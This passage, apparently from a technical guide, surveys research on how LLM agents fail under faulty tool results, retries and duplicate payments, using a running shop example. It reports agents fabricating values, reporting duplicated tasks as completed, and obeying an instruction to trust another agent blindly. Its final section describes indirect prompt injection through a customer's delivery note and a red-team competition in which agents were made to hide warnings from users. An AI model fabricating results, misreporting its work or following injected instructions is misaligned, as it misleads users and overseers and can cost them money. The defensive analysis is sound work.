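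With the full monitor, fabrication fell from 17.3% to 10.8% of runs and correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3%. Without the relevance check, fabrication was 13.4% and correct answers were 54.7%. Correct answers rose by more than 20 percentage points for both Llama models. Claude Haiku 4.5 fabricated less, but its correct answers fell by 5.7 points. The supervising model was stronger than any of the agents, so part of the gain may come from its advice. A company that already uses its best model as the agent might gain less. On the other hand, the recalculation step rejected some correct answers, which a better version could avoid.

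On partial results, fabrication fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%, for two reasons. First, the supervision begins only after an error, and a truncated result does not produce one. In 224 of the 324 runs with this fault, the monitor never acted. Second, its checks compare the answer with the data the agent received. The answer of 32,000 would pass all of them, because it addresses the question and recalculating the total from the retrieved rows gives 32,000 again. To reject it, the monitor would need information from outside the truncated result, such as the number of rows in the original data.

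### Instructions to be honest

A simpler remedy is to instruct the model to be honest. Kaynar and colleagues added a short instruction to report when data was unavailable and never to fabricate a value no tool had returned. Fabrication fell from 17.3% to 13.7%, and the share of correct answers barely changed. Most of the improvement came in cases where the tool returned an explicit error. When permission was denied, for example, fabrication fell from about 15% to 6%.

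On partial results it went from 38% to 40%, effectively no improvement. The agent in the revenue example could follow the instruction exactly and still answer 32,000, because the figure came from a tool's data.

Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Failure-Transparent Agents*, found a larger effect in a benchmark that gives models a failed tool result and tests only what they report afterwards. Across six models and 3,600 human-labelled responses, models falsely reported success in 22.8% of cases. An instruction to be transparent reduced this to 9.3%, and a stricter policy called a structured evidence contract reduced it to 0.8%. None of the tasks could be completed, so an honest report was the best possible outcome. The result is good evidence that instructions can improve how a model reports a failure, but it provides little evidence about faults the model has not recognised.

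### Whether models notice a fault

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) measured whether agents recognized a fault separately from whether they recovered from it. The study used 24 tasks from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, an established set of tool-use tests. Each faulted trial contained one fault, after which calls worked normally. In three of the conditions, the agent received an explicit error: a timeout, a missing tool or a rejected argument name. In the fourth, the tool returned a wrong value in the right format, such as a number off by 20 to 60% or a list missing one item.

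Six models completed 1,920 trials, including 384 with no fault. In 226 of the trials meant to include a fault, the fault never occurred, usually because the agent did not call the affected tool. Kraishan excluded those 226 and analysed the remaining 1,694 trials, including the 384 with no fault. He then used a language model to classify whether the agent had treated the tool's result as a problem. This model was given the result and the agent's next message, but not whether a fault had occurred.

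Agents reported a problem in 91.3% of trials with an explicit error and 58.8% of trials with a wrong value. The three explicit errors produced almost identical rates, although they call for different responses. The 58.8% may overstate how often agents noticed the wrong value, because they also reported a problem in 26.8% of fault-free trials. The labels are also imperfect. Kraishan labelled 92 trials by hand and agreed with the labelling model on 85.9% of them.

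In one pair of models, telling agents to check briefly after every call whether the result was as expected did not help. They noticed 60.6% of wrong values without the instruction and 59.6% with it.

Kraishan measured recovery by comparing the final state of the test environment, such as its files and bookings, with the state the same model reached in a fault-free run. Two fault-free runs matched only 63.3% of the time, so that is the baseline. The match rate fell to 39.9% when a tool was missing and to 60.4% when a tool returned a wrong value, the latter within normal variation. Wrong values can still cause harm, because a value that the agent only reads can make its report false without changing any file or booking.

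### Whether reasoning helps

A *reasoning model* works through a problem in generated text before it answers or acts. Kraishan compared three such models with ordinary models from the same families. The reasoning models detected faults less often, by 9.3 percentage points on average. In the Claude pair, the reasoning model detected 82.0% of faults and the ordinary model 88.2%. The rates were 78.6% and 82.5% in the DeepSeek pair, and 67.5% and 84.0% in the Qwen pair. However, the reasoning models were 10.4 points more likely to change their next action after a fault, and they recovered about as often as the ordinary models.

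Kaynar and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. When they made their four agents act without writing out any reasoning, fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6% overall and from 38% to 52% on partial results. The two studies compared and measured different things.

| | RetryRealistic | *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The same models with and without written reasoning | Reasoning models and ordinary models from the same family |
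| Condition with less reasoning | The agent outputs actions directly | An ordinary model, still told to work step by step |
| Faults | Nine types, six of them persistent | Four types, each occurring once |
| Measure | Whether the final answer was right | Whether the next message treated the result as a problem |
| Effect of more reasoning | Fewer fabricated answers | Fewer problems reported, more changes of plan |

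These results are compatible because the studies differ in what they compared and what they measured. RetryRealistic compared some reasoning with none, while Kraishan compared a dedicated reasoning phase with ordinary step-by-step work. Writing a few sentences about a result before using it may prevent many errors, and longer deliberation may add little. Kraishan's method also counts an agent as not noticing a problem if the agent doesn't mention it. Reasoning models might more often notice problems without mentioning them, which would fit their greater tendency to change course, but the study cannot confirm this.

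Reasoning did not make the RetryRealistic agents more successful either. They answered correctly 45.6% of the time with it and 45.5% without it, though reasoning did turn some fabricated answers into honest failures. Kraishan's results on reasoning also come from just three pairs of models. The difference in noticing was clearest for Qwen, and one of the DeepSeek models sometimes wrote tool calls as plain text, which never ran. A shop should therefore not assume that a reasoning model will catch bad data, but it has good reason to let the model write something before it acts.

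### Recovery when another route exists

Three benchmarks measured whether agents could still complete a task after a fault. *When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents ToolMaze, a benchmark of 400 tasks that use 270 simulated tools. Agents attempted each task without faults and with four kinds of fault. The fault was either an explicit error or corrupted data in a valid format, and it either disappeared after one call or remained. An agent counted as having recovered if it retried successfully, found another route, or stopped when no route was left. The table shows average recovery rates for nine models whose instructions warned that tools might fail.

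| | Fault disappears after one call | Fault remains |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit error | 81.4% | 38.1% |
| Corrupted data | 27.7% | 17.6% |

Retrying is enough to fix a temporary error, and agents do it well. A retry is harmless for a lookup but can duplicate a payment. Corrupted data caused far more trouble, even when a single retry would have fixed it. Among the six models whose size is public, a tenfold increase in size was associated with a gain of 17.9 percentage points in tasks completed without faults, but only 4.9 points in recovery.

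The warning made a large difference for some models. With temporarily corrupted data, Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 6.75% of tasks without the warning and 43.25% with it, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 5.75% to 27.75%. Two differences may explain why Kraishan found that an instruction to check results had no effect. The ToolMaze warning was more specific, telling agents to check for missing fields, unreasonable values and wrong types, and to stop if no tool could do the job. ToolMaze also made the corrupted data detectable by common sense, for example by returning a negative price or Tokyo's weather for a question about Beijing. A truncated list of otherwise correct revenue figures contains no such clue.

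Detecting a fault does little good if the agent does not know which other tools it could use. *Outcome Monitors* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, 2026) describes a program that learns regularities from fault-free runs, such as that a price is always above zero. When a result breaks one, the program attaches a warning and a list of other tools that could do the same step. On 80 difficult ToolMaze tasks with corrupted data, this raised the average completion rate of four models from 10.9% to 28.1%. A warning without the list had no measurable effect. Without the program, two DeepSeek models completed 27 of 160 tasks whether or not they had a reasoning phase.

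Among faults modelled on real incidents, the program caught 25 of 30 that broke a rule about structured values but only 6 of 27 in which the corruption was inside plausible text.

ToolBench-X, from *Beyond Function Calling* (Tian, Shi and colleagues, 2026), covers a wider range of faults. Each of its 1,106 tasks includes a fault that an agent could overcome. A tool might no longer match its documentation, have its arguments lost or altered in transit, crash, return its result in a new format, or contradict another source. The best of 12 models, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite, solved 51.3% of the tasks, followed by GPT-5.4 with 45.3%. Models did best with changed formats (58.1% on average) and worst with lost or altered arguments (26.0%).

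To find out why agents failed, Tian and colleagues gave five models another chance at the tasks they had failed in a sample of 200. Ten extra rounds raised the share solved by 3.5 to 11.5 percentage points, while a short description of the fault raised it by 25.5 to 35.5 points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 53.5% with extra rounds and 77.5% with the description. Most of these agents could evidently deal with the fault once they knew what it was. But the descriptions came from researchers who had created the faults and knew which answers were wrong, so the gain is an upper limit on what better diagnosis could achieve. In the benchmark's one direct comparison of reasoning, Qwen-3.5-35B-A3B solved 41.9% of tasks with its thinking mode and 37.2% without it.

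*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) reports much better results from tests of Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o on 20 simple tasks, such as booking a meeting. Agents that alternated between reasoning and acting recovered from 38 of 47 faults (80.9%), while agents that also wrote reflections on their failures recovered from 35 of 52 (67.3%). With so few faults, the difference could be due to chance.

In a separate test by Gupta, agents completed 97.5% of runs with partial responses, compared with 93.75% when a service limited how often they could call it. This is consistent with the poor results in RetryRealistic because the two tests measured different things. Gupta checked whether the right booking or order existed at the end, and an agent can often book a meeting correctly after reading an incomplete response. RetryRealistic tested factual answers, which incomplete data makes wrong. The ranking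 of the two faults is also fragile, since each percentage comes from 80 runs and the gap between them is three runs. For the shop, Gupta's measure suits a tool that places orders, while RetryRealistic's suits one that answers questions about them.

### How far the results apply to the strongest models

Most of these tests used models that newer ones have since overtaken.

| Study | Models tested |
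|---|---|
| RetryRealistic | Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.1-70B, DeepSeek-V4, Claude Haiku 4.5 |
| *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* | Claude Haiku 4.5 with and without thinking, DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3 with and without thinking |
| ToolMaze | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GLM-5.1, MiniMax-M2.7, three Qwen models |
| ToolBench-X | GPT-5.4, GPT-4o, Gemini 3.1 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite, GLM-5.1, Kimi-K2.6, MiniMax-M2.7, three Qwen models |
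| ReliabilityBench | Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o |

The exact percentages therefore should not go into a risk assessment of a newer model. Stronger models will probably recognise negative prices and contradictory dates more often. The weakness with plausible but wrong results is more likely to persist, because such results may contain no sign of the error.

The best evidence on newer models comes from Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026), in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*. They asked agents how many of 400 catalogue records met two or three conditions, while the catalogue service ignored or misread part of the request and returned a plausible count. Three recent OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna, gave wrong answers in 70.2% of these runs, compared with 74.0% for seven models with publicly available weights.

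Such faults also occur outside tests. Dip and colleagues sent plausible but mistaken requests to 15 public research services, and 11 of them answered at least one without returning an error. Some ignored a misspelled filter and returned the unfiltered count, which in one case was 691 times too large.

In their remedy, the host makes extra requests whose results must add up. Suppose the shop has 100 late orders, 30 of them from France. A working search returns 30 for France and 70 for elsewhere, which add up to 100. A search that ignores the country returns 100 both times, which adds up to 200 instead of 100, so the host can detect that the count is wrong.

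Once a check has failed, the host can prevent most wrong answers by withholding the suspect count from the model. For the seven open models, attaching a warning to the count left 70.1% of answers wrong. Adding permission to answer that the count "cannot be determined" reduced this to 18.2%, with a range from 0% to 59% between models. Withholding the count reduced it to 1.7%. For the three GPT-5.6 models, withholding reduced wrong answers from 70.2% to 0.5%. The same permission had almost no effect without a failed check, much as the honesty instruction had no effect on partial results in RetryRealistic.

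This safeguard can withhold a bad count but cannot correct it. When a quarter of tasks had faults, agents with the safeguard answered 67% of the questions and got 3.3% of those answers wrong, compared with about 25% for agents without it. The method also needs a service that accepts the extra requests, and it misses any fault that leaves the sums intact. On nine real services, with one filter name altered in the documentation, it reduced wrong answers from 89.8% to 21.3%, a much weaker result than in the purpose-built catalogue.

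## How one error spreads through a system

A wrong tool result does more damage when other parts of the system act on it. An agent may use one wrong number to make a plan, fill in later tool calls and instruct another agent. Each step can drop the details that would have shown the number was doubtful.

### From a stock figure to a purchase order

Suppose the shop also runs an agent that keeps its shelves stocked. When stock of an item falls below 100, the agent should order enough to bring it up to 300. The shop has 240 blue mugs, 200 in its main warehouse and 40 in a smaller one. The stock tool queries both warehouses and adds up their replies. One morning the main warehouse does not reply in time, so the tool counts it as zero, records the timeout in its own log and returns this:

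```json
{ "item": "mug-blue", "in_stock": 40 }
```

| Boundary | What crosses it | What is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Stock tool to the model's input | `"in_stock": 40` | Only one of two warehouses replied |
| Model's input to its plan | "Blue mugs are running low, reorder" | The source of the figure and the time of the lookup |
| Plan to a later tool call | A forecasting tool receives `"stock": 40` and returns "sold out within 5 days" | The forecast depends on the doubtful figure |
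| Agent to stored memory | "Blue mugs sell out quickly" | The figure, its date and the call that produced it |
| Stock agent to purchasing agent | "Urgent: order 260 blue mugs" | Any stock figure that the second agent could check |
| Purchasing agent to supplier | An order for 260 mugs at €8 each, €2,080 in total | The reason for the order |

The supplier receives a valid order for mugs the shop does not need. Every component after the stock tool handled its input reasonably, and the only record of the timeout is in a log that none of them reads. The forecast makes matters worse because it looks like separate evidence, although the forecasting tool calculated it from the same 40. The stored note can outlast the fault and prompt another unnecessary order next month. A false figure planted by an attacker could spread the same way.

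The stock tool could return the total with the number of warehouses that replied and the time of the count. The model may still drop these details when it writes a plan or a message, so the host should store the original result and attach its identifier to every order based on it. Ordinary code can then look up the result and block the order if a warehouse is missing. This works only if each agent and tool along the way preserves the identifier and the stock service reports missing warehouses, which a third-party service may not do.

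### What RITE found in e-commerce workflows

In *RITE*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured how such errors affect the final result. Using inputs from production logs, they ran nine e-commerce workflows from an industrial platform, including product recommendation and coaching for people who sell on live video. In each recorded run, they chose intermediate values that later steps used. For each one, they prepared three versions of the record up to that point, one with the correct value, one with a plausible wrong value, and one with an explicit failure.

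The researchers prepared 501 cases, in 167 sets of three versions each, and tested ten models on them. In each case, the model received one version as its own history and continued freely for up to 25 steps. The model always had a way to recover, because calling the original tool again would return correct data.

| Version | Tasks solved, range across models | Runs in which the model noticed a problem |
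|---|---|---|
| Correct value | 72–83% | Not applicable |
| Explicit failure | 51–56% | 47–59% |
| Silent error | 28–40% | 21–34% |

Silent errors cut success rates roughly in half. Claude Opus 4.8 lost the least, but it kept only 53% of the success rate it had with correct values. Zhang and colleagues counted a problem as noticed only if the model identified it and took a step to deal with it.

Noticing a silent error was often not enough to solve the task. Models that noticed one solved 65.5% of the tasks when they called the original tool again and 38.7% when they did not. Models repeated the call in fewer than one in ten silent-error runs.

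In one run, an error seemed better supported as it spread. GLM-5.2 had to decide whether to recommend finance or pet content to a user. The researchers had relabeled an article the user had read, changing its category from stocks to cats. The model took the long reading time as a sign of interest in pets and requested summaries of videos the user had watched. The videos covered comedy and daily life, not pets, but the model treated the absence of finance videos as further evidence that the user was interested in pets. It then called a keyword tool, which returned "cat litter" and "canned cat food", and it recommended pet content.

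In another run, Qwen3.6-35B fetched the correct start and end times for a live broadcast. When a later tool returned no data, the model discarded those times, made up a ten-minute window, and drew the wrong conclusion from it.

Models solved the fewest tasks when the error came early in a workflow (30.9%, compared with 39.5% for late errors), even though they noticed early errors more often than later ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because an early error has more steps in which to spread. Only 13 of the 167 errors were late, so the size of the difference is uncertain. The type of error mattered more than its position. Models solved 14.0% of tasks when a category was too broad or too narrow, and 50.7% when one item had been swapped for a similar one.

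Some wrong values are harmless. A judging model estimated that 146 of the 167 errors would change the business outcome. The others included a watch time of 77 seconds instead of 64, which made no difference because both figures were above the 60-second threshold.

As a remedy, the researchers also asked three of the models to consider whether to verify each tool result before using it. The models noticed more errors and repeated more calls, but solved only slightly more tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 noticed more errors but solved no more tasks. For the stock agent, a fixed rule that blocks orders based on incomplete counts would be safer than a general instruction to be suspicious.

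The success rates depend on a strict judging model. In a sample of 100 runs, it accepted 69 answers, while most of the human judges accepted 89. Since the same model judged all three versions, the differences between them are more reliable than the absolute rates. RITE also tests a single error that a repeated call would fix. Repeating the call wouldn't help if the main warehouse stayed offline, because the stock tool would still return 40.

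### Errors that pass between agents

When the purchasing agent receives the stock agent's message, it could question the order or carry it out. In *MAS-FIRE*, Jia, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested how the arrangement of agents affects this. They injected 15 types of fault into three systems, each running on GPT-5 and then on DeepSeek-V3. MetaGPT writes software in a fixed sequence of roles. Table-Critic answers questions about tables, and one of its agents can send a faulty answer back for correction. Camel shops on a simulated website using two agents, one instructing the other.

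The score is the share of tasks that a system could solve without the fault and still solved with it. The table compares the fixed sequence with the review loop.

| Fault | MetaGPT | Table-Critic |
|---|---|---|
| A plan that cannot be carried out | 44–56% | Over 89% |
| Conflicting roles for one agent | 24–32% | 79–91% |
| Contradictory or vague user instructions | At most 14% | 17–41% |
| An instruction to trust another agent's output | 0% | 6% with GPT-5, 71% with DeepSeek-V3 |

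A review loop helped against most of these faults because an error had to pass a check before it reached the final answer. For the last fault, the researchers disabled that check by telling the reviewing agent to trust another agent completely, and then put errors into the trusted agent's reasoning. GPT-5 obeyed and almost always let the errors through, while DeepSeek-V3 often disregarded the instruction and corrected them. Camel and MetaGPT both scored 0% under this fault. The purchasing agent's instructions should therefore not tell it to accept every request from the stock agent.

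Another fault, similar to the loss of uncertainty in the mug example, replaced facts with plausible errors, added invented reasoning or deleted qualifiers such as "likely". MetaGPT kept 45% of its successes under this fault with GPT-5 and 23% with DeepSeek-V3. It kept over 90% when the fault instead removed essential information from a message, because its agents could find the missing details in a shared record of messages. Camel, which has no such record, kept about 67% in that case.

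These comparisons do not isolate the effect of the arrangement, because the three systems worked on different tasks. Each system also attempted each task only once per condition, and newer models may respond differently.

Jia and colleagues recommend checks between stages and validation against several independent sources. The purchasing agent could, for example, compare the reported stock with yesterday's count minus the mugs sold since then. That would expose a sudden drop from about 240 to 40. However, the check requires an extra call and would raise a false alarm whenever someone had moved or written off mugs without recording it.

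### Estimating the chance that a fault gets through

A simple formula shows why even rare faults matter in a long task. Let *p* be the chance of a fault at each step, *d* the chance that the system catches a fault before it spreads, and *n* the number of steps. A step then produces an uncaught fault with probability p(1 − d), and the chance of at least one uncaught fault in the whole task is:

```text
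P = 1 − (1 − p(1 − d))^n
```

The part raised to the power *n* is the chance that every step passes without an uncaught fault. For a task with 20 steps and a 2% chance of a fault at each, the results are:

| Faults caught (*d*) | Chance of at least one uncaught fault (*P*) |
|---|---|
| 0% | 33% |
| 50% | 18% |
| 90% | 4% |

To bring *P* down to 1%, the system would have to catch about 97.5% of faults. When *P* is small, it is roughly n × p × (1 − d), so halving the number of steps reduces *P* about as much as halving the fault rate.

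The value of *d* depends on the type of fault. If agents reported problems at the rates Kraishan's did, and every report led to a correction, *P* would be about 3% for explicit errors and 15% for wrong values. RITE suggests these figures are too optimistic, since models often noticed an error and still failed the task. An assessment should therefore estimate *d* separately for visible and silent faults, and count a fault as caught only if the system stops it from affecting the outcome.

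The formula assumes that faults are independent, but steps that share a component can fail together. Suppose the stock service gives wrong figures on one day in fifty and correct figures on all other days. A lookup on a random day still has a 2% chance of being wrong. But a task that makes 20 lookups in one day has a 2% chance of meeting any fault, rather than the 33% the formula gives. On a bad day all 20 lookups are wrong, and the shop could order too much of everything at once. Here the formula overstates how often tasks meet a fault and does not measure how severe the faults are.

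Dependence between checks can have the opposite effect and make the formula underestimate *P*. If two checks each miss 10% of faults independently, together they miss 1%, and *P* in the example falls to 0.4%. If both rely on the same stock service, they may miss exactly the same faults, and *P* stays at 4%. Two agents built on the same model may also miss some of the same faults.

In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) gave groups of agents questions that required facts from several documents, and inserted false information into the agents' input. Average accuracy fell by about 2 to 4 percentage points, depending on the model, when only one agent received the false information, and by 16 to 27 points when every agent that read the shared input received the same falsehood. The second condition exposed more agents to the error, so the larger drop may not be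 entirely due to the agents sharing the same falsehood. But the results do show that extra agents offer little protection if they all start from the same false information.

Errors can also become more likely after the first one, as in the cat example, or a later step can correct them. *P* is therefore best used to compare designs, for example with and without a check, not to forecast how many orders will go wrong.

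A *fallback service* is an alternative that the host uses when the main service fails. It helps against correlated faults only if it does not depend on the same components. For resilient systems, Google recommends redundant compartments to handle local failures and some compartments with different reliability and security properties to handle global ones. A second copy of the stock tool would survive a crash of the first, but it would query the same unreachable warehouse. A nightly stock count stored elsewhere would still be available, though out of date. The shop would have to pay for this second source, maintain it and show how old its figures are. A fallback also does not help with silent errors, because the host gets no signal to switch.

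### How retries multiply

The simplest response to a timeout is to retry, which works well for brief faults. The IEEE Computer Society's *Retry Strategies in Distributed Systems* calculates that a single retry raises the apparent availability of a service from 99% to 99.99%, because a request now fails only if both attempts fail, and 1% of 1% is 0.01%. This calculation assumes that the two failures are independent. If the first attempt failed because the service was overloaded, the second will probably meet the same overload and add to it.

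Several layers of software may each retry a failed call independently. Suppose the host tries to call the stock tool up to three times, the tool tries to reach the warehouse service up to three times per call, and the warehouse service tries to query its database up to three times per request. One request to the host can then cause 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 database queries. If the model also calls the tool three times, the maximum is 81. Three attempts is a common setting. It is the default, for example, in the AWS toolkit for connecting Kotlin programs to Amazon's cloud services.

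An engineer's account on DZone, a website for software developers, describes how retries overwhelmed an inventory service that had only been slow. The service's slowest requests went from taking about 0.2 seconds to 1.2 seconds. The ordering software that called it timed out and tried three times, and another layer above that retried as well, so a single click produced between 9 and 27 calls. This is a *cascading failure*, which Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures* defines as one that grows over time through positive feedback.

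A retry limit contains this growth. AWS's *REL05-BP03 Control and limit retry calls* recommends retrying at only one level of a system, and its 2022 edition suggests at most one retry for services lower down. Software should also wait longer before each attempt and vary the delay at random, so that clients do not all retry at once. With fewer retries, more brief faults reach the agent or the user. A limit also gives little protection when a call has a side effect, because a single retry can pay a supplier twice.

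### A payment that happens twice

Suppose the purchasing agent pays the supplier's €2,080 invoice. The payment service transfers the money, but its reply gets lost, and the host records a timeout. If the agent or the host repeats the call, the shop pays twice, for a total of €4,160. The timeout alone cannot show whether the first request never arrived, has finished or is still in progress.

*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested how agents handle this uncertainty. Nine models worked with six simulated services, including billing, email and a support desk, in 25,930 runs. A hidden ledger recorded every completed action, so Li could count duplicates even when the agent did not detect them.

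The six strongest models usually checked whether an action had gone through before repeating it. When the action had finished and only the reply was lost, they duplicated it in 0.5% of runs. When the request was still in progress, they duplicated it in 56% of runs, because they checked, found nothing and sent it again before the first request finished. When the network delivered a successful request twice, the agent saw no error and had no reason to check, and duplicates occurred in 74% of runs.

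Li proves that checking alone cannot always stop an agent from resending a delayed request. If a request never arrived, the agent must send another to complete its task. A delayed request looks the same as a lost one until it finishes, so any policy that eventually resends lost requests will also resend a delayed one if the delay is long enough.

Waiting helps only if the agent waits longer than the delay. With a fixed delay of 90 seconds, a program that waited two minutes before checking got the right result, with every action done exactly once, in 99% of runs. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting up to an hour got the right result in 84% of runs, and the average run took 50 minutes.

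An *idempotency key* is an identifier that the caller attaches to an action so that the service performs it only once. If the service receives the same key again, it returns the original outcome. Li compared a setting in which only a few actions accepted keys with one in which every action that needed a key accepted one. The table shows how often four of the models caused a duplicate.

| What happened | What the agent saw | Few actions accept keys | All such actions accept keys |
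|---|---|---|---|
| The action finished, but its reply was lost | Timeout | 9% | 4% |
| The action finished, but the service reported an error | Server error | 21% | 6% |
| The action was still in progress | Timeout | 61% | 9% |
| Half of a batch finished | Timeout | 25% | 0% |
| The network delivered the request twice | Success | 74% | 7% |

Overall, duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. The remaining duplicates occurred because agents left the key out of the first attempt or changed it for the retry, for example by adding "-retry1". Ordinary code should therefore create the key and reuse it for retries.

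Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, calculate the key from the agent's identity, the type of action, its content and a time window. A retry in a later window gets a new key, so the payment may go through twice. Two genuine, identical orders in the same window get the same key, so they may count as one. The shop can avoid both problems by using the invoice number as the key.

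Keys work only if the service supports them and stores them for long enough. A second payment provider would not recognise the first one's keys, so switching to a fallback after a timeout can also cause a double payment. A key can stop the shop from paying twice for the mugs, but it doesn't correct the mistaken stock figure that led the shop to order mugs it didn't need.

Automatic retries can cause duplicate actions even when the model is careful. When Li added software that silently repeated failed calls, the share of runs with every action done exactly once fell from 72% to 50%, because the software created the duplicate before the model could check. The host should therefore turn off automatic retries for payments that lack a key. The agent's report is a poor safeguard, because the agent reported the task as completed in 90% of the runs with a duplicate.

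### Staged actions and human approval

The shop can also limit the damage by separating the decision to buy from the purchase. In a *staged action*, the agent prepares a draft, and ordinary code or a person releases it later. The host might hold the mug order for an hour and check the stock again. If the main warehouse is back online, the new count is 240 and the host cancels the draft. The shop could lose sales during the delay when an item really is running out, and the second check will miss the error if the warehouse is still offline.

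If an action is reversible, the shop can undo a mistake, for example by cancelling the order before the supplier ships it. But someone has to find the mistake in time, and the supplier may charge a fee. Reversal also may not remove all the harm. Li counted a refunded double charge as a duplicate because the customer had still paid twice, if only for a while.

Human approval can stop an action that no automatic check has flagged. In Li's tests, agents could not check whether some actions had gone through. The strongest models asked a human operator for help in 87% of the faulty runs with such actions, and duplicates occurred in 13%. For actions that agents could check immediately but that had no protection against repeats, the duplicate rate was 28%. The agents had trusted checks that could not show a request still in progress. However, the simulated operator could see what had happened and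 always answered within 15 simulated minutes.

An employee at the shop would have less information. The request to buy 260 mugs includes a sensible reason and no sign that a warehouse failed to reply. The approval screen should show the original stock result, its time, any missing warehouses and the previous day's count. Approval takes staff time and delays every order, and people who approve dozens of routine orders a day may stop reading them. The shop could require approval only for orders that exceed €1,000 or rely on incomplete data, but an undetected fault affecting many products could still produce many €900 orders without review.

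Adding one safeguard can also weaken another. Li tested a program that checked for a completed action before allowing a retry and told the model it would do so. The check could not detect requests that were still in progress. In those cases, GPT-6 Sol asked the human operator for help in 3% of runs, down from 12%, and its duplicates rose from 50% to 71%.

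## Compromised plugins and hostile instructions in tool results

A deliberate attack can cause the same wrong order or double payment as an accidental fault, but average fault rates are of little help in estimating how likely an attack is. A warehouse service that times out on 2% of mornings will probably do so at about the same rate next month. An attacker, however, chooses the content and timing of a false message and the company to target. A shop with no attacks in two years could have ten in the week after someone learns how to trick its assistant into issuing refunds.

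An attacker can also keep trying. If each attempt independently had a 0.5% chance of success, an attacker who made 200 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.995^200). Real attempts are not independent, because attackers learn from their failures and some targets resist every attempt. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), therefore advises evaluators to adapt their attacks to each new system and to measure success over repeated attempts.

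Attackers can plan around a safeguard. One who knew that orders above €1,000 needed human approval would keep each fraudulent order at €990.

### Four routes into an integration

| Route | Boundary that fails | What the attacker gains |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile instructions in retrieved data | Host and model: instructions and data reach the model as the same kind of text | Use of the agent's tools, within the agent's permissions |
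| A misleading tool description | Host and tool: the host accepts the plugin maker's text and places it in the model's input | Influence over which tools the model calls and with what arguments |
| A plugin altered after approval | Host and tool: the approval covered older code | Everything sent to the plugin, and whatever the account running it can reach |
| Stolen credentials | Tool and the system behind it: the system accepts anyone who holds the credential | Direct access to the data, without involving the model |

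### Hostile instructions in retrieved data

*Indirect prompt injection*, which CAISI also calls agent hijacking, is an attack that places instructions in data the model will later read. For example, a customer might fill in an order's delivery note with text that resembles a message from the shop's management about refunds. When an employee later asks the assistant to summarise new orders, the host fetches the record and adds the note to the model's input, beside the employee's request. The database has worked correctly, and the result fits its schema because a note may contain any text. If the model treats the note as an instruction, it may call the refund tool. The customer needs no password because the assistant already has permission to issue refunds.

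The most detailed public measurement of this risk comes from a competition that Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran with the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers. CAISI helped to analyse the data. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the competition's design and results. Over three weeks, participants attacked 13 models for $40,000 in prizes. The website hid the models' names so that nobody could favour a particular one.

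The organisers wrote 41 scenarios. The agent used tools such as shopping or banking services in 18 of them, wrote code in 15, and operated a computer through screenshots in 8. Each scenario began with a harmless task already under way. The participant controlled one piece of outside data, such as an email or a code comment, and had to make the agent take a specified harmful action. In one scenario, a user asked the agent to check for urgent emails. The participant controlled a marketing email and had to get the agent to mark a warning about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

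In 32 scenarios, success required both the harmful action and an acceptable final reply. A program checked the action, and a second judge scored the reply against criteria that always included hiding the attack. In the email example, the user had to receive a summary that looked normal. Seven scenarios required only the action, and two required only an acceptable reply.

After removing duplicates, the researchers counted 271,588 attempts by 464 people, of which 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. Some attempts succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Tool use was the most vulnerable setting, at 4.82%, compared with 3.13% for computer use and 2.51% for coding.

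These averages hide large differences between tasks. Excluding four scenarios from a trial round, participants successfully attacked Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 remaining scenarios and Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of them. A company that uses Claude Opus 4.5 might therefore be much easier to attack through some workflows than others. General ability was also a poor predictor of resistance to attacks. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 scored about the same on a test of scientific knowledge, but attacks on Gemini succeeded almost twice as often.

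The success rates understate the risk in one respect, because they exclude most harmful actions that the agent failed to hide, and a payment to a thief is a loss even if the agent mentions it. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but only about half of those also passed the check on its reply.

The rates are too high in another respect, because participants could read the whole conversation before writing their text and knew the exact tool call they had to trigger. An outsider attacking the shop would have to guess much of this. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks and warn against reading them as real-world frequencies. They did not test attacks spread over several turns.

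The researchers also replayed 2,679 successful attacks against all the models. Attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 worked on each of the others 44% to 81% of the time, while none of those that had worked on Qwen3 VL 235B worked on Claude Opus 4.5. One set of nearly identical attacks succeeded in 21 scenarios and against nine models. Switching the purchasing agent to a different company's model may therefore protect the shop less than expected, because text that hijacks the stock agent may also hijack the purchasing agent.

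Newer models may resist attacks better. In the replay, 16% of the attacks succeeded against Gemini 3 Pro, which the researchers had added for that test, compared with 45% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists further rounds of the competition up to August 2026, so the results for the 13 models are from an early round.

### Separating untrusted data from authority

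Dziemian and colleagues argue that training models to resist hostile text is not enough, and they call for systems that keep untrusted data away from decisions about which actions to take. For example, the shop's host could pass each delivery note to a model that has no tools and let it return only one of a few labels, such as `gift message` or `address change`. The model that can issue refunds would receive only the label, so a hostile note could still cause a wrong label but could not give that model new instructions.

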